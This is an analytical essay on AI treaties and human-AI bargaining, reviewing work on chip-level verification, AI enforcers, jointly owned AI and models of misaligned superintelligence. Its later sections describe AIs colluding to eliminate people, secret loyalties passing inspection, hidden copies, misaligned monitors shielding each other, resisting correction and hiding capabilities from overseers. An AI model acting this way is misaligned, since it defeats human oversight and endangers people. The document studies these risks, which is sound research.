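Agreements to limit AI would be easier to keep if each side could check what the other's chips were doing. Aarne and Petrie propose putting a small security processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could confirm, for instance, that a training run stayed below an agreed size, while revealing nothing else about the run.

Rivals would have to trust these processors. They could design one together, or each bloc could supply its own, with every chip carrying both and shutting down if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored devices.

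Besides reporting, the processors could block forbidden computations, under rules that no state could change alone. Aarne and Petrie think that verification without enforcement would probably be more stable. With verification alone, if one side stops verifying, the other can drop its own limits immediately. If the chips enforce the rules and one side secretly finds a way around them, the other side stays restricted until it finds its own way out, and the cheat can build up a lead in the meantime. Enforced rules would be better if a breach lasting only hours could be decisive, which they don't find very plausible at present.

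They also calculate when a state would rather cheat. Suppose the state values winning the race at 1.5 times the current balance of power and losing at nothing, and cheating first gives it a 75% chance of winning. If a renewed race carried no risk of catastrophe, cheating would be worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13 times as much as complying. A catastrophe risk of around 10% would remove that advantage. This threshold depends heavily on how much the state values winning. With the other assumptions unchanged, a control-seeker who valued winning at ten times the current balance would cheat unless the risk of catastrophe was above 87%.

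A state might get around hardware limits by hoarding chips that lack the processor, or by finding algorithms that achieve more within those limits. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI hardware by withholding a licence that the chips need to operate. They describe this as a less explosive version of MAIM. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but a follower could threaten it to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

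They also expect leaders and followers to want different promises. A leader would rather promise not to threaten anyone's security than promise to preserve the balance of power. A follower that accepted the weaker promise, about security, might later face weapons that nobody had thought to ban, and by then it would be too far behind to demand better terms. So it should ask for the stronger promise while it still has some leverage.

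### AI that enforces a treaty on its makers

A declining state can't credibly threaten to fight next year over a small loss, because by then it would probably be defeated. Fearon notes that if the state could bind itself to fight anyway, it would keep its bargaining power and wouldn't need to attack now. Forethought suggests that AI could provide such a commitment. A state could authorize an AI system to retaliate against breaches, even when retaliation no longer served the state's interest. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, designed to launch nuclear missiles if an attack killed the leadership, was a crude version of this. By contrast, an AI system could punish a small breach lightly.

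In the two-period case, a machine that would fight unless it got 0.28 units would secure that much, because the rising state expects only 0.72 from a war. If the machine could also make a war destroy half of everything instead of a fifth, the rising state would expect only 0.45, and the machine could hold out for 0.55. Waiting would then be worth up to 1.55 units, compared with 1.28 from attacking now.

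But the rising state could build a machine that also insisted on 0.55. Neither machine would back down, and the two states would fight a war that neither wanted. A false alarm could have the same result. The safest design would therefore respond mildly at first and leave time to correct errors, though this would give a cheat time to extend its lead.

The leader could also bind itself. Forethought imagines each state installing AI systems that would damage the state's own assets if it broke the treaty, with inspectors from the other side confirming that they would do so. But the systems' behavior would be hard to verify, because an AI with a secret loyalty, like those Davidson and colleagues describe, could pass every inspection and then side with its makers. A leader might also build a new AI elsewhere and use it to disable the old one.

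### A jointly built enforcer

If neither side trusts the other's machines, they could build one force together. Forethought suggests an impartial military run by AI systems that both sides design and that can act only to uphold the treaty. In the past, any world police force strong enough to do its job would have been extremely valuable to capture. Forethought hopes that AI could remove the danger of capture, because both sides could check the AI systems' motives and make them very hard to alter.

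The enforcer can be weaker than the rivals combined, because it only has to help whichever one is attacked. If two rivals each have a strength of 1, even a small force is enough. But if one of them grows to 3, the enforcer needs a strength of more than 2 to save the other. So it has to grow with the gap between them, and it may become able to rule both. The world would then have a single highest authority, and whether power was still widely shared would depend on how well the founders had designed that authority.

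Rivals could also make themselves harder to separate. Members of the European Union have merged their trade policies, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. A state that depends on its rival's chip factories or power stations would hurt itself by breaking with that rival. This protection would weaken if AI let the leader replace everything its partners supplied.

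Forethought is unsure whether such a deal between great powers would work, but is more hopeful than not, partly because states could combine several of these devices. One worry is that leaders might find the most promising devices too strange to use.

### Agreements that expire

Rivals who can't foresee the distant future could reach an agreement that covers only the next twenty years and commits them to negotiate again near the end. States often do something like this. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* examined a random sample of international agreements and found that states were more likely to set a time limit when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible, since nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out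 to be.

A time limit reduces what the leader gains by cheating, because the leader can wait for the agreement to expire and then use its strength openly. For the same reason, the agreement does little for a follower that falls behind. In Forethought's example, two equal powers would divide the 10,000 units equally. If they bargained again when the follower had a 5% chance of winning, and divided the surplus equally, the follower would get about 1,850 units. With a 1% chance, it would get about 440. Both sides would also have reason to race for a stronger position before the deadline, and that race might destroy the agreement before it expired.

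### One AI with several owners

Instead of dividing resources, rivals could own one powerful AI together and agree on how it should weigh their interests. They could give each owner a fixed weight, such as 50%, and have the AI maximise the weighted sum of what the owners want. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that this plan is generally inefficient when the owners hold different beliefs, meaning that both would prefer some other policy at the time of signing.

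In their example, Alice and Bob will share a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If their robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

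According to the theorem, every efficient policy contains bets of this kind. The AI starts with a weight for each owner and multiplies it by the probability that the owner's original beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed. Influence therefore shifts toward owners whose predictions come true. The weights stay fixed only if the owners' beliefs give the same probabilities to what the AI observes.

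Small disagreements about probabilities can add up to a large difference in weight. Suppose two states begin with equal weights, and ten independent events occur, each of which the first state thought 60% likely and the second 40%. The first state's weight is now about 58 times the second's, or 98% of the total. If both have logarithmic utility, the AI divides resources in proportion to the weights, so the second state's share falls from half to about 2%. If both are insatiable, the second state gets nothing. But if the first state has no use for more than 80% of the resources, the AI gives the other 20% to the second state, however low its weight.

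A promise of fixed shares therefore conflicts with efficiency when the owners disagree about the future. They can keep the shares fixed and give up a bet that each expects to win, or take the bet and risk losing nearly everything. Efficiency here is judged by the owners' own beliefs. If the cake is in fact equally likely to be either colour, Alice and Bob will each average 15 from their bet, less than the 20 they would get from cutting the cake in half.

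Joint ownership also brings back the commitment problem. Critch and Russell note that the owners must remain willing to honour the contract after the AI has settled their bets, and an owner whose share has dropped to 2% has little reason to. Their model doesn't cover what the owners do after building the AI. Guaranteeing each owner a minimum would reduce the expected gains but give a losing owner more reason to stay. The owners could also compare their evidence before signing, which would leave them less to bet on.

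### What the law does when circumstances change

People who sign an agreement before superintelligence arrives can't list everything it should cover. O'Keefe gives three reasons in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*: the parties won't know which outcome will occur, they won't know all the possible outcomes, and some outcomes may be unlike anything they have experienced. He suggests they agree in advance to be bound by certain later decisions and set limits on how those decisions are made. For example, the parties could promise each other "a fair share of usable energy" and name an arbitrator to decide what that means once they know what energy is worth.

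Under American contract law, courts can already release people from a promise if a smaller shock destroys a basic assumption behind it. A shipowner doesn't have to sail into a port where rebels have threatened to sink every ship. But if the Suez Canal closes and a 10,000-mile voyage becomes a 13,000-mile one, the shipowner still has to deliver the cargo at the agreed price.

Treaty law has a similar rule, known as *rebus sic stantibus*, or "things thus standing". A state may leave a treaty after a fundamental change that the parties didn't foresee, if the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A leader with superintelligence might well claim such a change. But according to a legal scholar whom O'Keefe quotes, no state has ever won a court case with this argument. A treaty could also block the argument by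 stating that its terms still apply if one side gains a decisive advantage, since the parties would then have foreseen the change. The rule doesn't apply to treaties that establish a boundary, so a division of territory in space might be harder to escape legally than a promise of yearly payments.

Flexible terms help honest partners adapt, but they also make it easier for a powerful partner to reinterpret its obligations. All these legal tools work best when both sides will obey the court or arbitrator. O'Keefe's methods could settle what the leader owes, but enforcing that obligation would still require one of the other devices.

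### Treaties that met a large shift in power

O'Keefe does not discuss how legal arrangements fared in earlier upheavals. A few well-known cases can't show how often treaties survive a shift in power, but they suggest what helps a treaty survive one.

In 1817 the United States and Britain agreed to keep only a few small warships on the Great Lakes. The United States later became far stronger than Canada, and the agreement is still in force. In 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, but it changed its mind the next year. The United States gave up little by keeping the agreement, because it could have built a fleet quickly if it had needed one.

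The Antarctic Treaty remained in force after the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its most powerful signatories. The European Community survived German reunification in 1990, which made its largest member even larger, and Germany then agreed to replace its currency with a shared one. In both cases, the stronger countries had little to gain from breaking away.

The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with a Soviet Union of roughly equal nuclear strength and withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker. The United States gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, so it broke no rule. Russia still had enough missiles to deter an attack, but it couldn't make the United States stay in the treaty.

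Hong Kong is closer to the case of a leader that has promised to share. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the 1997 handover. China's economy was smaller than Britain's in 1997 but about five times as large by 2020. In 2017 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the treaty a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. In 2020 China imposed a national security law on the city, which Britain called a clear breach of the treaty. China denied breaking it, and Britain had no way to enforce its reading.

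## What changes when AI systems have aims of their own

A superintelligence with aims of its own might need nothing that people have, whereas China and Britain each knew that the other side consisted of people, who need food, workers and trading partners. If such an AI competes for control itself rather than serving as someone's tool, a broad coalition has to include it, and the AI needs a reason to keep people in the coalition.

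The question arises as soon as AI systems act as if they pursue goals that differ from the ones their developers intended, whether or not the systems are conscious.

### What an AI would pay for human help

A common hope is that people and AI will remain partners because each will need the other. Mohseni (2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. The partnership counts as a success only if people end up better off than they were before AI. A peaceful agreement that both sides accept can still fall short of this standard, because bargaining guarantees people no more than their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. An AI that could take their land or energy can push that point below what they have today.

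In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. Four quantities matter most:

- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people.
- Alignment, α, is the weight the AI gives to human welfare. The remaining weight, 1 − α, goes to its own goal.
- If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of the welfare they had before AI.
- If bargaining fails, the AI loses a fraction γ of its full output.

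If an AI cares nothing for people and has nothing to fear from them, α and γ are both zero. Working alone, it produces a fraction θ of its full output. If it leaves people a share x in return for their help, it keeps 1 − x. It therefore gains from the partnership only if x is less than 1 − θ.

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands three times as productive, so people need only a third of all resources to live as well as before. An AI that could do half its work alone would give up as much as half of all resources in trade, which is more than people need. An AI that could do 80% of its work alone would give up a fifth at most, leaving people worse off than before AI. In this example, trade stops protecting people once the AI can do more than two thirds of its work alone.

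Greater capability alone doesn't change this limit, because it multiplies what the AI makes by itself and what it makes with human help by the same factor. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share to the limit, 1 − θ, but no higher.

People can also get a larger share if they are able to do damage. If they can destroy a fraction γ of the AI's output, the limit on their share rises to 1 − θ + γ. For example, if people could destroy a fifth of the output of the AI that is 80% independent, it would give up as much as 40% to avoid a fight. But if its output then grew fivefold and people could still do only the same amount of damage, γ would fall to 4% and the limit to 24%, which is below the third they need.

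These limits are the most the AI would concede to people, and it would concede less if it had strong bargaining power. Suppose it has nearly all the bargaining power, and people would lose half their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed. The AI can then hold them to about half their pre-AI welfare, even if it can produce nothing without them.

### How much the AI would have to care

An AI that neither needs nor fears people will keep them as well off as before only if it cares about them. Let α be the weight it puts on their welfare and 1 − α the weight it puts on its own goal. Each unit of resources it leaves them reduces its goal output by κ, its capability. Let v be what people gain from the last unit they need to get back to their old standard of living. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power leaves them that unit only if α × v is greater than (1 − α) × κ, that is, if α is greater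 than κ/(κ + v).

In the example where people need a third of the resources, v is about 1.1. In the middle column below, v stays at that value as the AI improves. In the last column, human productivity rises in step with the AI's capability.

| AI's capability, κ | Alignment required if only the AI improves | Alignment required if people's productivity keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
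| 10 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.48 |

The exact numbers depend on the units chosen for each side's welfare, but the middle column rises towards 1 regardless. A more capable AI gives up more of what it wants with every unit it leaves to people, so it has to care about them more to leave the same share.

Near-perfect alignment is therefore necessary only if the AI's goals are insatiable in the strong sense that the value of an extra unit to the AI grows without limit compared with its value to people. Mohseni also solved the model for thousands of combinations of parameter values. When independence, the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

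An AI with a limited goal might still object to human control. Suppose people want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably. Correction interferes with the AI's goal, so the AI accepts oversight only if it cares enough about people. The more reliable the oversight, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it.

Mohseni states that several premises of the argument are assumptions. The argument assumes that as AI improves, it needs people less and bargains better, while people lose more from a conflict and can do less damage relative to the AI's output. These assumptions are plausible for a superintelligence that can run its own factories, but new kinds of human work might keep appearing, or people might deliberately keep AI dependent on them. The argument's standard is also much stricter than survival, because a world in which people are slightly poorer than before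 AI fails it, as does one in which they are extinct.

### Leverage that only some people have

The model at first treats humanity as one party, but in practice different people control different things. If several countries can each supply the chips an AI needs, the AI can buy from whichever asks for the least. However badly it needs chips, the suppliers then have a reason to undercut each other until they get only what they would have had without a deal. A group has leverage only if the AI can't get the same help elsewhere, or if all the suppliers bargain together.

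Coalitions among people therefore matter even when the other party is an AI. Rival governments that each make a separate deal with it could give away an advantage they would have kept by acting together.

Leverage may also help only the few who hold it. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of people control an input that the AI needs. Even if the AI cares nothing for them, they stay better off than before AI until it can produce about 92% of its output alone. When it can produce half alone, everyone else already needs its alignment to be 0.81 to be better off than before AI. The gap comes from assuming that the majority bargain less effectively and lose more in a conflict. How the majority fare would then depend on whether the 5% chose to share, as in a contest between people.

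### Giving AI systems something to lose

The law currently treats AI systems as property, so a company can switch off or retrain one whose aims it dislikes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a payoff of 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

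Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, because courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. A contract that banned attacks wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines and trading bans could deter it from breaking the law.

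Trade makes peace an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, so each side still has to believe that the other will stay peaceful. Peace also depends on trade lasting. If there were a 0.1% chance in each round that trade would end permanently, the expected total would be only about 3,000, and attacking a peaceful partner would yield more.

Salib and Goldstein think trade between people and AI could survive long after AI becomes better than people at every task. If an AI's time is valuable enough, it gains by leaving less valuable work to people, much as a surgeon who types quickly still gains by hiring a typist. This shows only that people add something, but they also have to add more than the share they need to live on. In Mohseni's example, an AI that is 80% independent gains less than that share from their help.

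The proposal is mainly for AI of middling power, which could hurt people badly but would risk a lot by trying. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could overpower everyone at no risk, and that a weaker AI might use its property to become that strong. They would therefore deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, since huge numbers of copies that coordinated easily could lose any incentive to keep the peace. They also suggest that people might build a device that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. In Mohseni's terms, such a device would keep γ high.

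### Why a powerful AI might take less than everything

An AI that can steal from people without being punished may still gain more by taking less. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) starts with a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants something that people produce. Suppose it could seize 100 units this year, but people would then have so little reason to work that it could take only 10 units a year afterward. Or it could tax them 40 units every year. Taxing is better if the AI values each year's units more than two thirds as much as the previous year's.

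An AI that expects to run for thousands of years may well be that patient. Some safety researchers have suggested training AI systems to care only about the near future, to make them less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that this training could make a powerful system more destructive.

Rivalry between AIs could have a similar effect. If people can move their work from one AI's territory to that of another that takes less, the first has a reason not to drive them away. If an AI will have only one chance to rob them, people can produce just enough to live on, leaving little worth stealing. An AI that wants more then has to pay in advance. In Thompson's analysis, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish or escape the AI, and it cares little about the future.

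This conclusion is more hopeful than the usual story of a superintelligence that takes everything, but the outcomes Thompson counts as better can still be terrible. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people and look after them only to the extent that it raised their output.

The taxation argument also depends on people being worth more to the AI than the resources they use. If the AI could earn 60 units a year by running the same land and power stations itself, it would gain more by replacing people than by collecting 40 from them in tax, and a more patient AI would find replacement even more attractive. Mohseni points out that most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

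Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, expects that an AI that no longer needs people will have less reason to harm them. People who had lost most of their influence would be easier to eliminate, but the AI would gain less by doing it. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today, though they would if they ran the major governments. Barnett, who also favours legal rights for AI systems, thinks economic growth could still give everyone a comfortable retirement.

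Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything of theirs. But an AI that wants land, energy or metal could outbid people for it without violence. Hunter-gatherers lost most of the world's fertile land to farmers, who wanted the land whether or not the people living on it were a threat. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI with satiable goals.

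A critic who replied to Barnett's post argued that the bargain Fearon expects both sides to prefer to war may be extortion. As war becomes less risky for the AIs, they can demand more for not starting one, until all they need to offer people is a painless death. The critic assumes that the AIs would make their demands together.

### Whether AIs would unite against people

AIs with different goals would be rivals, but people might not be able to play them off against each other. This is mainly because the AIs could negotiate with one another much faster than with people, and might agree how to divide everything before people knew that talks had begun. Rival European empires did something similar in 1884 and 1885, when they met in Berlin to settle rules for claiming African territory and no African ruler took part.

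But empires also fought each other, and weaker peoples sometimes benefited. The Iroquois kept much of their independence for decades by balancing France against Britain, but lost that leverage when Britain defeated France in 1763. AIs with unrelated goals would have only a common enemy to unite them, while AIs that each care somewhat about people would also share that concern.

The model of purges by Acemoglu and colleagues shows how an AI might protect people even if it didn't care about them. Suppose two AIs have powers of 4 and 5, and people have a power of 1.5. None of the three has a majority of the total, 10.5. If the weaker AI helped to eliminate people, the stronger one could then eliminate the weaker one, so the weaker AI has a selfish reason to refuse. People are safe here as long as their power is greater than the difference in power between the two AIs.

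That protection disappears if the AIs can make a binding agreement to spare each other. They could then eliminate people and divide everything in proportion to their power, which would raise the weaker AI's share from 38% to 44%. If the weaker AI wanted to maximize its expected share, it would agree whenever it thought the risk of betrayal was below about 14%, which is also people's share of total power. If the AIs were equally strong and people had only 1% of the power, each AI would have to be more than 99% sure that the other wouldn't betray it. This partly supports Barnett's argument, since the AIs would gain little from eliminating weak people and would risk betrayal by trying, but only while they can't be certain of one another.

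### Allies that can read each other's minds

The claim that control-seekers cooperate poorly rests on experience with people, who can't directly check what an ally intends. An AI might be able to examine another AI's code, or run a copy of it in many simulated situations to see whether it would cheat. Two AIs could also merge by building a successor that gives an agreed weight to each one's goal and handing it all their resources.

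If two allies merged into a single successor, they would avoid a final fight with each other. In the earlier example of three equally strong control-seekers, a reliable merger would raise each ally's chance of seeing its goal prevail from 25% to 50%. This could work even if each ally valued only total control, because the successor could toss a coin and serve only the winner's goal, and the loser would have no forces left to dispute the result.

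Nobody knows whether AIs could trust such arrangements. An AI with a secret loyalty might pass inspection, or keep a hidden copy of itself outside the merger. But if copies of one model ran most of the economy and shared a goal, they could act as a single party from the start, without needing an agreement.

Reliable inspection could also help people choose AI partners that were actually on their side. They would have to understand the method themselves, though, because an AI that planned to exclude them could give them a faulty one. AIs would have no comparable way to check people's promises, which might make people the least trusted members of any coalition.

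Partly aligned AIs might be better allies, but Mohseni finds two reasons why their support for people could weaken. If several AIs care about people, each would rather that another provide that support. AIs that give less away also keep more resources for growth, so the less caring ones hold a growing share of resources over time.

Punishment can stop this if the expected penalty is larger than the share that aligned AIs give up. Suppose aligned AIs give up 20% of their resources to people, while misaligned ones give up nothing. Other AIs act as monitors. When nearly all of them are aligned, they catch 80% of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half of their resources, so the expected penalty is 40%. But misaligned monitors don't report anyone. Once more than half of the AIs are misaligned, the expected penalty drops below 20%, and the misaligned ones take over.

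Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the AI population. Human monitors would need to be able to tell what the AIs can do, but an AI that expects people to shut it down for being too capable has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned.
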